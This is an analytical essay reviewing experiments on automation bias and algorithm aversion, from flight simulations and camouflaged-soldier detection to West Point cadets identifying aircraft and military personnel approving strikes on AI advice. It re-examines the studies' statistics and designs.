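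The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. Asked afterwards, they estimated that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. Those who estimated more incorrect directives had followed fewer of them (correlation −.44). A summary sentence in the NASA report states the opposite, but the signs in the report's table clearly support this reading. These students may have checked the aid because they were suspicious of it, or they may have noticed more of its mistakes because they checked. Commission errors correlated more strongly (.66) with agreement that the aid let the student off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

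Skitka also tested some remedies with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot helped to watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Pairs made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no difference, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify directives. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives (43%), compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary instructions, but they made no fewer omission errors.

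In targeting, several people may review the same label. Given the result for pairs, a second reviewer who sees the same screen may add less protection than the organisation expects. However, the co-pilots had other work to do and only the pilot could press the buttons, so the experiment is weak evidence about a reviewer whose sole job is to look for errors.

### A camouflaged soldier at Fort Sill

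*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments with a task closer to target identification. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, for about three-quarters of a second each. Half showed a soldier, whose camouflage varied in effectiveness. After each photograph, a "contrast detector" displayed "present" or "absent", and the students then gave their own answer with no time limit. The detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the students knew how accurate it was.

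The students answered wrongly on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that the students over-relied on the detector more than they under-relied, whatever its accuracy.

That conclusion compares two rates with different denominators. A detector that is right 90% of the time makes only 20 mistakes in 200 slides. At those two rates, the students would have made about five errors on those 20 slides and 23 on the other 180, which gives a rough comparison with the detector.

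| Detector's accuracy | Detector's errors in 200 slides | Students' errors in 200 slides (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 37 |
| 75% | 50 | 33 |
| 90% | 20 | 29 |

By these estimates, students with the two weaker detectors did much better than those detectors alone. Students with the best detector did worse than if they had always followed it, so they relied on it too little overall, even though they were more likely to be wrong when it was wrong. The advice may not explain all of the gap between 27% and 13%. If the detector's mistakes fell on harder slides, students would have made more errors on those slides even without advice.

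In earlier experiments from 1999, students saw the detector's verdict only after they had given their own answer. At the end, they chose whether to use their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly chosen slides, earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Even among students who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers.

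Nearly a quarter of the participants said they trusted themselves more than the detector. Others thought they should earn the reward coupons by their own work, a reason given by about 17% of those with the detector and 44% of those whose advice came from another person. This preference also leads people to reject advice, but it is not a judgement about the advice's accuracy.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets of experiments to timing, because people can use the advice as a shortcut only if they see it before answering. This is plausible, but the experiments also used different measures. One set recorded about 200 separate answers from each student, while the other recorded a single all-or-nothing choice at the end. Dzindolet and colleagues call the comparison indirect evidence.

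Before the task, the students predicted that the detector would make about 14 errors in 200 slides and that a human helper would make 46. This confidence in the detector was evidently not enough to make most of them stake their reward on it. In a follow-up experiment, feedback on the detector's superior performance reduced under-reliance, whether it came after each slide, at the end or both.

Dzindolet's team reused the Fort Sill slides in three studies with Cameron University students, published as *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). Scharowski and colleagues use an example from this work to show that trust and reliance can diverge.

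### Why people stop checking

In Kathleen Mosier and Skitka's original definition, automation bias occurs when people use an automated cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Someone who follows the aid instead of searching for information will usually be right if the aid is good, but will have no warning when it is wrong.

Dzindolet and colleagues cite a fatal example from civil aviation. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, typed part of the code for a navigation beacon into the flight computer. The computer listed a beacon at Bogotá first among the matches, and the crew selected it. The aircraft turned towards Bogotá, which was behind it, and crashed into a mountain.

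The shortcut can also lead people to consider fewer options, even if they keep looking. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan. Similarly, a commander who receives a ranked list of courses of action might reject the top option but never consider one that the software left out.

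Skitka distinguishes two explanations for commission errors. People may not look at the other evidence, or they may look at it and give it less weight than the computer's advice. Her flight experiments recorded button presses, which cannot show whether people looked at the other evidence. On a military display, placing the original image beside the system's label could help an analyst who would otherwise not look for the image, but would do little for one who sees it and still believes the label.

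Omission errors need a different explanation, since there is no advice to use as a shortcut. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues therefore treat missing advice as a test of complacency and incorrect advice as a trigger for automation bias. Complacency here means people stop monitoring because they assume the system is working.

One common explanation for complacency is divided attention. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1993 flight simulation study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues that included automated monitoring. Participants over-relied on the automation when they also had two other tasks to do by hand, but not when monitoring was their only task. An analyst who follows a radio conversation while software searches a video feed is in a similar position to the participants with three tasks.

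Skitka's results complicate this explanation. If the students with the aid watched the gauges less so that they could concentrate on the joystick, they should have followed the moving target more accurately than the students without it. They did not, and both groups rated the task as equally difficult and reported the same effort.

A reduced sense of responsibility may explain part of this. People often work less hard in a group when they think someone else will do the job, and Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that a person paired with a computer may do the same. The correlation between commission errors and off-loaded responsibility among Skitka's students is consistent with this. But the students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than why they did it.

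In experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray, participants ran a simulated orange-juice plant and could switch each part between manual and automatic control. Their use of automation depended on how they rated its ability relative to their own. They seldom changed their choice during a session, even after a part had failed. Dzindolet and colleagues infer that making an aid more accurate will not increase its use until people believe it is better than they are. This would help explain why students who overrated their own eyesight ignored a detector that outperformed them.

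### Steady aids and rare failures

Parasuraman and colleagues also varied whether the automation's accuracy stayed constant. It stayed at 87.5% for one group and 56.25% for another. For a third group, it alternated between those levels every ten minutes. Both groups with constant accuracy over-relied on the automation, while the third group relied on it appropriately.

Automation that was right little more than half the time also led to over-reliance, so this result depends on accuracy being steady rather than high. A 1997 paper by Indramani Singh and colleagues suggests that everyone may have begun with the same level of trust, and that changes in accuracy then made those who saw them more sceptical and watchful. In that paper, making signs of automation failure more conspicuous did not change the result.

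The evidence on whether people over-rely more on more accurate aids is mixed. Dzindolet and colleagues cite two studies that found this effect, but did not find it in their own slide experiment. There is still reason to expect it, because checking a more accurate aid turns up fewer mistakes. Skitka's aid gave 88 correct directives and six wrong ones, so a student who checked them all would have made about 15 checks for each mistake found. If the directives had been 99% accurate, it would have taken about 100. People who find so few mistakes may well check less often, which makes each failure more likely to pass unnoticed.

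A military image classifier might work well for weeks in one region, then begin to mislabel vehicles often when the enemy introduces a new decoy. The weeks of steady performance might have made its operators less watchful, as steady performance did with Parasuraman's participants. The errors would also come in a cluster, whereas most experiments spread them evenly.

### Students, soldiers and newer systems

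The participants in both Skitka's experiment and the Fort Sill slide search were students, and none of them faced the consequences of striking the wrong target. Skitka's students took part for course credit after two five-minute practice flights. Trained operators might check more, although Skitka reports that pilots in two-person crews also showed automation bias in a companion NASA simulation. That simulation had no pilots working alone for comparison, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped.

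Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that combat may reverse the error, making under-reliance on automation a bigger problem than over-reliance, which "may not exist at all" among such motivated people. Their framework predicts that people put more effort into a task when failure has serious consequences, and so rely less on automation. They also cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. They called for experiments in more combat-like conditions to test this prediction. It leaves out the effect of fatigue and extra tasks, both common in combat, which under their own framework should make people rely more on automation.

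Later experiments with AI advice support the finding that people often neglect good advice. The U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) reports an online game in which players decided each round whether to cooperate. Players could request suggestions from an AI, which in some versions of the game were always the best move. Two-thirds of the players' decisions disagreed with the AI, regardless of how many mistakes it made. The players were members of the public, not soldiers. They also had to ask for the advice, so some may never have opened it, whereas a label that appears automatically on an image is harder to ignore in this way.

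Confidence was linked to reliance, as it had been in the orange-juice plant. Players who said they knew the game well used the AI less and scored significantly worse than players who claimed less knowledge. The least competent players were the most likely to say they trusted the AI, yet they neglected its suggestions. A questionnaire would have identified them as the players most at risk of relying on the AI too much, when they actually relied on it too little.

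The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues is consistent with Dzindolet's timing explanation. Its participants also answered before they saw the advice, and they usually kept a wrong first answer even when the advice was right. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiment does not test the effect of timing directly.

Experiments of this kind are poorly suited to testing the older findings about complacency. In the study by He and colleagues, for instance, participants answered logic questions in sets of six and had no other task. Parasuraman's participants had three tasks and long periods of steady automation before their monitoring got worse. A person answering six questions has little time to become complacent, so a low rate of over-reliance in such an experiment does not predict how an analyst will behave towards the end of a long shift.

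## Do future officers follow wrong advice when identifying targets?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or members of the public with no military role. Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who become Army officers when they graduate. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice less than half as often as civilians of a similar age. A close check of the counts supports this finding. A second finding, that cadets and civilians were equally averse to good advice, is probably an artefact of how the researchers counted. The study's design also cannot show that military training made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice.

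### Three features and ten aircraft

The task comes from an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants look at a picture of an aircraft and decide whether it belongs to their own country's military or an adversary's. They identify it by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail.

Participants begin with five practice aircraft, with nothing obscured and no time limit, and learn after each one whether they were right. They then identify ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the first five of these, something partly obscures the aircraft, but participants can still identify it by comparing its features with the guide. The last five are harder, and one of the three features may be completely hidden.

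After each answer, participants see a message with advice from a team member, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The message says that a tested adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", and that an untested one is "still undergoing testing and being trained" to do so. Participants then see their first answer again and give a final one.

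The advice can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations of source, description and correctness. In a ninth condition, participants learn that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stands. The software assigns the conditions at random, so the advice is wrong about half the time, regardless of its source or how the message describes that source. A real system that was wrong that often would be useless for choosing between two answers, but nothing in the message indicates this to participants.

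### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn gave this task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

The researchers expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people's knowledge of it increased. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, while people who know a little would rely on it too much, because beginners tend to overestimate their understanding (a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect). They expected people who know a lot to recognise when to use it and when to check it.

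To test this, the researchers gave each participant a background score from 0 to 1. Familiarity with AI and experience using it each made up 40% of the score, and two quiz questions made up the other 20%. The quiz was hard, and only 25 participants answered both questions correctly.

The results had roughly the predicted shape. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of switching rose from 20% for people with the lowest background score to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. Familiarity alone gave a steeper curve, rising from 19% to 29% and then falling to 22%.

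The curve plots how often people switched, whether or not they were right to. About half of the advice was right, so some of the switches at the peak corrected a mistake. The curve therefore cannot show that people with a middling background relied on AI too much, or that those with little background were wrong to resist it.

The downward part of the curve also rests on fewer people than the figures suggest. With other characteristics held constant, the fitted model is

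log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × B − 1.547 × B²

where B is the background score. The curve peaks at B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. For most people in the study, then, the model links more background with more switching. (The unadjusted averages peak earlier, at around 0.2.) The 16% at the far end appears to be the model's value for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the study's summary table, the same equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background at all.

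An appendix to the study has better evidence that knowledge helps. It covers switches that either corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one. Among participants who had identified fewer than three of the five practice aircraft, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background increased. This measure does account for whether the advice was right, but it leaves out advice that people rejected. Someone who made one good switch and rejected five good recommendations would still score 100%.

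Participants who did worse in practice also switched more often. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after more than 25% of the AI's advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. The best performers also responded more to how the AI was described, switching about 20% of the time when it was described as tested and 16% when it was described as untested. The worst performers switched about as often in both cases.

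Participants switched their answers most often for a tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still being tested, they switched more often for the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect an algorithm to do better than a human analyst even when both are still being tested.

### Cadets and civilians of the same age

Kahn and colleagues reasoned that officers under pressure to act quickly might hand decisions to a system they do not understand, or that their training might make them more careful. In May 2025, they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets and compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

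To measure errors, they used only the AI's advice on the five easier aircraft, where participants could have worked out the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

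The estimates in the third row come from a regression limited to trials with wrong advice. It adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, attitudes to AI and AI background. Unlike the simple comparison of 3.9% with 9.0%, it also accounts for each person completing several trials. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. In the regression, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times a civilian's.

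The cadets' result is based on only 20 errors, so their true rate could be well above or below the estimate. It also doesn't cover the harder aircraft, where a hidden feature would give an operator more reason to want advice.

The groups' different skill levels complicate the comparison. During practice, the cadets were 77% accurate and the civilians 52%, which is barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice from a source that seems well tested, so doing so is hardly a failure of judgement. The regression adjusts for practice accuracy, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill, so some of the difference between the groups may still come from the cadets' greater ability to recognise the aircraft.

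### What counted as rejecting advice

Like the civilian total, the cadet total appears to include every easier trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer. The 236 cadets each saw five easier aircraft, and AI advice appeared in four of the nine conditions, so about 524 easier trials would have included advice, close to the reported 516. If advice is right half the time, it contradicts half of people's first answers, however skilled they are. Counting only contradictions would therefore have given about 260 trials for the cadets and 780 for the civilians.

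Kahn and colleagues state that they used only the easier aircraft. The reported totals would also fit a count of contradictions across all ten aircraft, in which case the aversion figures would be sound. Their regression, also limited to the easier aircraft, contains 870 trials with wrong advice. If practice accuracy is a guide, participants' first answers were right in only about 610 of the easier trials with wrong AI advice, so the regression must include many cases in which the participant and the AI made the same mistake. The supplement shows a sample screen on which the analyst's advice and the participant's first answer are both "friendly".

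Including cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's distorts both percentages. It counts people as averse when they were right and the AI agreed, and it would count a civilian who made the same mistake as the AI and stuck with it as having correctly rejected wrong advice.

The table below gives rough estimates, based on the published figures, of how often this happened. The estimates assume that half the advice was right and that people identified the easier aircraft as accurately as the practice ones. Only the rows for aversion and for switching to a wrong answer show reported counts.

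| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 258 | 796 |
| Advice was right, first answer was wrong | 59 | 382 |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| Advice was wrong | 258 | 796 |
| Advice was wrong, first answer was right | 199 | 414 |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 20 | 143 |

The cadets could have rejected a useful correction in at most 59 trials, yet the study reports 229 cases of aversion. At least 170 of those would be cases in which cadets were already right and agreed with the AI. The same would be true of at least 336 of the civilians' 718 cases. The nearly identical aversion rates therefore do not show that the two groups were equally reluctant to take good advice.

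Kahn and colleagues predicted that cadets would be less averse, and they treat the similar rates as evidence against that prediction. They suggest that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. They also conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. If the totals include agreements, the figures do not support any of these conclusions.

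On the same assumptions, subtraction suggests that the cadets accepted right advice in 29 of the 59 trials where they needed it, and the civilians in 78 of 382. That would make the cadets much better at taking good advice, too. But if the AI had been right in 17 more of the cadets' trials, that 29 would be 46. The researchers could settle this by publishing separate counts for right and wrong first answers.

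The finding about wrong advice is much more robust. When cadets started with the right answer and then received wrong advice, they gave up their answer in about 10% of cases (20 of 199), compared with about 35% for civilians (143 of 414). Schemmer and colleagues call the share of right answers kept "relative self-reliance", which was about 0.90 for the cadets and 0.65 for the civilians. The 35% depends heavily on the assumption about civilians' initial accuracy, but the rate would still be 18% if every civilian had started with the right answer.

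The summary tables and the text also give different switching rates. The tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians across all the advice, while the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The tables may count every change of answer and the text only changes towards the advice. If so, about half of all changes went against an adviser who had just agreed with the participant, which would suggest a lot of careless clicking. In both sets of figures, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as civilians.

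### Tested advice and untested advice

The cadets switched after 8.5% of the advice from tested sources and 4.6% of the advice from sources still under test (roughly 88 and 48 switches, in about 1,040 trials each). They switched about as often for an AI adviser as for a human one (6.5% and 6.1%). The matched civilians switched about equally often for both kinds of source (11.7% for tested and 11.4% for those still under test), although the description did make a difference in the full nine-country sample.

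Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of "justified confidence", meaning that a person's expectations of a system match its accuracy. In this experiment, however, the sources described as tested were wrong as often as the untested ones, so the cadets gained nothing by following them more. The result shows that the cadets responded to a claim about testing, but not that they could tell good advice from bad.

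Responding to such a claim is still a sensible habit if its writers are reliable. An operator would want to know what "under these conditions" covers, but the cadets in the experiment could not ask and had no test results to read.

The aid was a short message about a friendly or enemy aircraft and contained no confidence score, but Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes it as a chatbot and reports that cadets were more likely to look at the tool's own confidence indicators. Unlike a general statement about testing, a confidence score can vary from one output to the next and help an operator spot a doubtful case.

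### Attitudes behind a similar trust score

The two groups' average trust scores were almost the same, but their answers to individual questions differed widely. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about AI | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
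| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| It is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians but also more worried about its dangers and less convinced of its accuracy. Averaging the answers into one trust score hides these differences. The question about accuracy is the most relevant to reliance, because an operator who thinks a person would do better has a reason to check the machine. Even so, the combined attitude score did not predict in the regression who followed wrong advice.

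### Can training take the credit?

Kahn and colleagues write that training appears to make appropriate use more likely, but that they cannot prove it. The headline of the Defense One article credits training without that caveat. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets' average background score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the civilians, and 33 of the 236 answered both quiz questions correctly.

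Yet knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the result. In the regression, people with higher background scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice, and the difference between cadets and civilians remained after the adjustment for background. The knowledge curve does not clearly explain it either. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets are further along it, towards the well-calibrated end. But their average score of 0.41 is almost exactly where the fitted curve peaks, so it would predict that cadets switch more than most people. (The comparison is approximate, because the researchers changed the weights in the score for the cadet study.)

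The results for human advice also count against an explanation specific to AI. The cadets switched 54% as often as the civilians after AI advice and 55% as often after advice from a human analyst. If lessons about AI had made the cadets more cautious, the gap between cadets and civilians should be wider after AI advice. Instead, the cadets seem to have been more reluctant to change their answers whether the advice came from an AI or a person. Greater skill, greater confidence, more effort or general military training could each explain this.

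The two groups also took part at different times, all the civilians in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and all the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because recognising wings and tails does not depend on technology and because most people's knowledge of AI has changed little. The first point is convincing, but the study measures willingness to follow advice, and about two and a half years of using chatbots, which can be fluent but wrong, could have changed that among civilians too. The researchers attribute some of the cadets' higher background scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. The similar gap between the groups for human advice suggests that timing is not the whole explanation, but only a new civilian sample could show how much it matters.

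The cadets were not a random sample. The researchers invited 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. These volunteers may have been more conscientious than the rest. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets all came from that one American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries. Even if every student had responded, the study could not have separated the effects of the academy's teaching from the traits cadets already had when they arrived.

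A better study would test the same cadets before and after a course on AI, alongside others who had not yet taken it. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### From the aircraft task to an operator's work

The experiment does not show why participants followed wrong advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates a weak form, in which people follow a system without consulting contrary evidence that is readily available, from a strong form, in which they follow it despite knowing of that evidence. A participant who switched to the wrong answer on an easier aircraft could fit either form. Participants had already looked at the aircraft when the advice arrived, which suggests the strong form, but someone who spent the ten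 seconds comparing wings might never have noticed the tail. The two forms call for different remedies, such as more time for the weak form and better grounds for doubting the system for the strong form.

The task was also short and simple compared with an operator's work. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, always gave their own answer before seeing the advice and could choose only "friendly" or "enemy", with no option to wait or ask for another sensor. Every error involved advice, so the low rate for cadets does not show whether they would notice an aircraft that the system had missed.

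The cadets also cannot represent officers who already use such systems. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches and mid-career officers, whose age and experience may lead them to treat advice differently. Serving personnel have taken part in strike-approval experiments, including 2,015 Israelis who mainly tended to be averse to the algorithm, according to an abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

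## Does AI advice change decisions about whether to strike?

An officer who accepts that a building holds weapons must still judge whether destroying it justifies the civilian deaths that the strike would probably cause. In two experiments, Israeli military personnel approved strikes less readily when the intelligence came from an AI system than when it came from human officers. Civilians in a simulated drone task, however, usually gave up their own judgement when a machine's advice contradicted it, and Australian trainee officers seemed to ignore AI labels. The experiments measured different things, so these findings do not necessarily conflict.

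### Two experiments with Israeli personnel

For *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In the main comparison, participants would assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts, according to *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description that predates the results. They might defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or less because of its limitations and doubts about who is accountable for its mistakes.

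In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when expected collateral damage was high. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

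Neither his essay nor the paper's abstract gives the size of the difference. The size matters for policy because a difference of two percentage points would hardly affect a campaign, while one of 20 points would change which targets a force attacks.

The result also seems to conflict with press reports that Israeli operators approved targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. One commenter on Schneier's post about the paper wonders whether participants behaved differently because they knew they were being studied. This could create a gap between the two sources of advice if participants knew that AI targeting was controversial and wanted to appear sceptical of it. If being watched only made them more cautious about every strike, it would not create that gap.

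### When is refusing a strike a mistake?

The abstract calls the result algorithmic aversion, but a lower approval rate does not show that officers should have followed the advice they rejected. Suppose officers review 100 proposed strikes, and the intelligence correctly identifies 70 of the targets. They approve 75 strikes when the intelligence comes from people and 55 when it comes from the system. With the system, they could be rejecting more of the correctly identified targets, more of the misidentified ones, or more of both.

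| | Human source | System, selective caution | System, blanket caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine targets approved, of 70 | 60 | 53 | 42 |
| Mistaken targets approved, of 30 | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| All strikes approved | 75 | 55 | 55 |

With selective caution, officers give up seven genuine targets and avoid 13 mistaken strikes, compared with 18 genuine targets given up and only two mistaken strikes avoided with blanket caution. The approval rate is 55% in both cases, so telling the two kinds of caution apart requires knowing which targets were genuine.

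The right answer is harder to define when deciding whether to strike than when identifying an aircraft. International humanitarian law prohibits civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, but Shereshevsky notes that the law leaves broad discretion. Two officers could agree on every fact about a target and still disagree about whether to attack it. An experimenter can specify that a target is genuine, but cannot specify the exact number of civilian deaths at which every reasonable officer would refuse to attack.

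The effect of collateral damage does not prove irrational aversion either. Suppose an officer puts military value and civilian harm on a common scale, which the law does not provide but which makes the logic easier to see. A strike then seems justified only if

p × V > H, or p > H / V

where p is the probability that the target is genuine, V is the military value of hitting it if it is, and H is the expected civilian harm. An officer thinks human intelligence is right 90% of the time and the system 80% of the time. If the expected harm is 30% of the military value, the officer approves both strikes. If it is 85%, the officer approves only the one based on human intelligence. The officer's trust in the system is the same in both cases, but a modest doubt about it changes the decision only when more civilians are at risk.

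Whether that doubt is reasonable depends on how accurate the system and the human officers are. If participants knew that the two were equally accurate, they would need another reason to treat them differently, such as being able to hold a person responsible. If they had no information about accuracy, they had to rely on their own estimates.

The absence of automation bias in these experiments does not show that officers relied on the AI appropriately. The experiments compared approval of AI intelligence with approval of human intelligence, not with how often the AI was right. If only 40 of the 100 targets were genuine, officers who approved 55 of the AI's recommendations would be relying on it too much, even if they approved 75 from people. They would also be relying too much on people, and comparing the two sources would not reveal either problem.

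Approval also seems to depend on factors unrelated to the evidence. Another commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's tables, says that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. A blog comment is weak support, but according to the abstract, trust did vary with individual predispositions. An approval rate therefore partly measures willingness to use force.

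### What the added detail could have changed

The abstract says that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion, but Shereshevsky's essay says that more detail eliminated the gap. Finding no statistically significant gap would not show that the gap was zero. If each experiment had about 1,000 participants, split evenly between the two sources, and each person judged one strike, the margin of error on the gap would be about six percentage points. An experiment of that size could easily miss a real gap of four or five points.

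It also matters whether the researchers assigned the extra detail at random. The commenter who cites the paper's tables says that both experiments compared AI with human analysts and that the second included explanatory data, in the form of three points of source data for each strike. If the detail differed only between the experiments, then anything else that differed between them, such as the participants, the scenarios or events in the war, could also have narrowed the gap. A stronger design would randomly assign both the source and the amount of detail within one experiment, then compare

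(human approval − system approval) without detail

with

(human approval − system approval) with detail.

With 500 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about nine percentage points. A significant gap in one experiment but not the other would not be enough to show that the detail made the difference.

Detail could also close the gap by raising approval of the system's strikes, or by lowering approval of the human officers' strikes. The latter might happen if detail exposed weak intelligence that participants would otherwise have accepted on an officer's word. A commander who wanted officers to use the system more would welcome higher approval of its strikes. Lower approval of the human officers' strikes would suggest that people had been too quick to accept intelligence from human officers.

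Even if the detail did cause the change, it may not have done so by explaining the model. A screen might show an intercepted call, a drone image and a record of visits to a building. An officer can use these to judge the target independently, but they do not show how the system weighed them. It might have relied almost entirely on the visits and classified a relative who came every week as a member of an armed group. The display would partly explain the output if the system selected the three items because they contributed most to it, but would only provide extra evidence if a designer had attached the available intelligence.

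An experiment could separate the effect of seeing the source data from the effect of seeing how the system weighs it by showing some participants the data and others only the system's weights for each type of data. The researchers would also need to show the same source data with the human officers' recommendations. Otherwise the system's recommendations would be better documented than the officers', as well as more transparent.

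Another commenter on Schneier's post, who describes past work with analysts, argues that people who can see some of a system's inputs cannot tell which others were left out. Three items pointing to a weapons store may persuade an officer, but the officer would also need to know about a fourth that pointed to a clinic.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

In the Australian experiments, the researchers decided in advance which decision was correct. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In video clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached or walked past a colleague and produced a rifle, a gun, a camera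 or a phone. The trainees could click to shoot or let the clip finish.

The cadets' orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers therefore counted shooting as correct if the stranger held a rifle or gun, and holding fire as correct if the stranger held a camera or phone. A third of the clips had correct text labels, a third had wrong ones and the rest had none. The labels were like those from Athena AI, a commercial system that identifies objects on a video feed. Each cadet saw 12 of the 24 clips.

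The first 54 cadets watched clear footage, and the labels showed no effect. The researchers then darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 cadets, expecting the labels to matter more when the footage was harder to see. The labels still made no significant difference.

| Correct decisions | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| With a correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| With no label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
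| With a wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The Australian paper attributes these figures to the clips with the rifle and camera, but they match its overall averages for all the clips.)

The experiments were too small to rule out a useful or harmful effect. The margin of error for the difference between correct and wrong labels is roughly eight percentage points for the clear footage and 12 for the blurred footage. The analysis also estimated a single label effect for the rifle and camera clips combined. Cadets rarely made mistakes about the rifle, so labels could not have helped much in those clips, and combining the two could have hidden a benefit in the camera clips.

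The camera caused most of the errors. By the model's estimates, when a stranger in military clothing had a wrong label, cadets watching clear footage made the correct decision 94% of the time if he held a rifle. If he held the camera, they made the correct decision 32% of the time and shot him the other 68%. With blurred footage, they shot the man with the camera about 80% of the time. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these errors to the camera's unusual shape, which they chose because real operations also involve unfamiliar objects.

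These numbers do not fit the researchers' conclusion that cadets hesitated to shoot. That conclusion assumes cadets were correct 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. Weapons appeared in about half the clips, so those rates would give about 82% correct overall, but the reported total is 77.6%. The percentages fit the total if 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were correct. On that reading, nearly a third of the shots were at someone holding a camera or phone, and the cadets were too quick to fire.

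*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, offers several reasons why the labels had so little effect. The researchers had warned cadets that labels could be wrong, and people often prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information. They also see a possible sign of under-reliance on AI, although half of the labels were wrong, so a cadet who ignored them was not ignoring reliable advice. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. With error rates this high, most cadets would have seen a mistake within the first two or three labelled clips.

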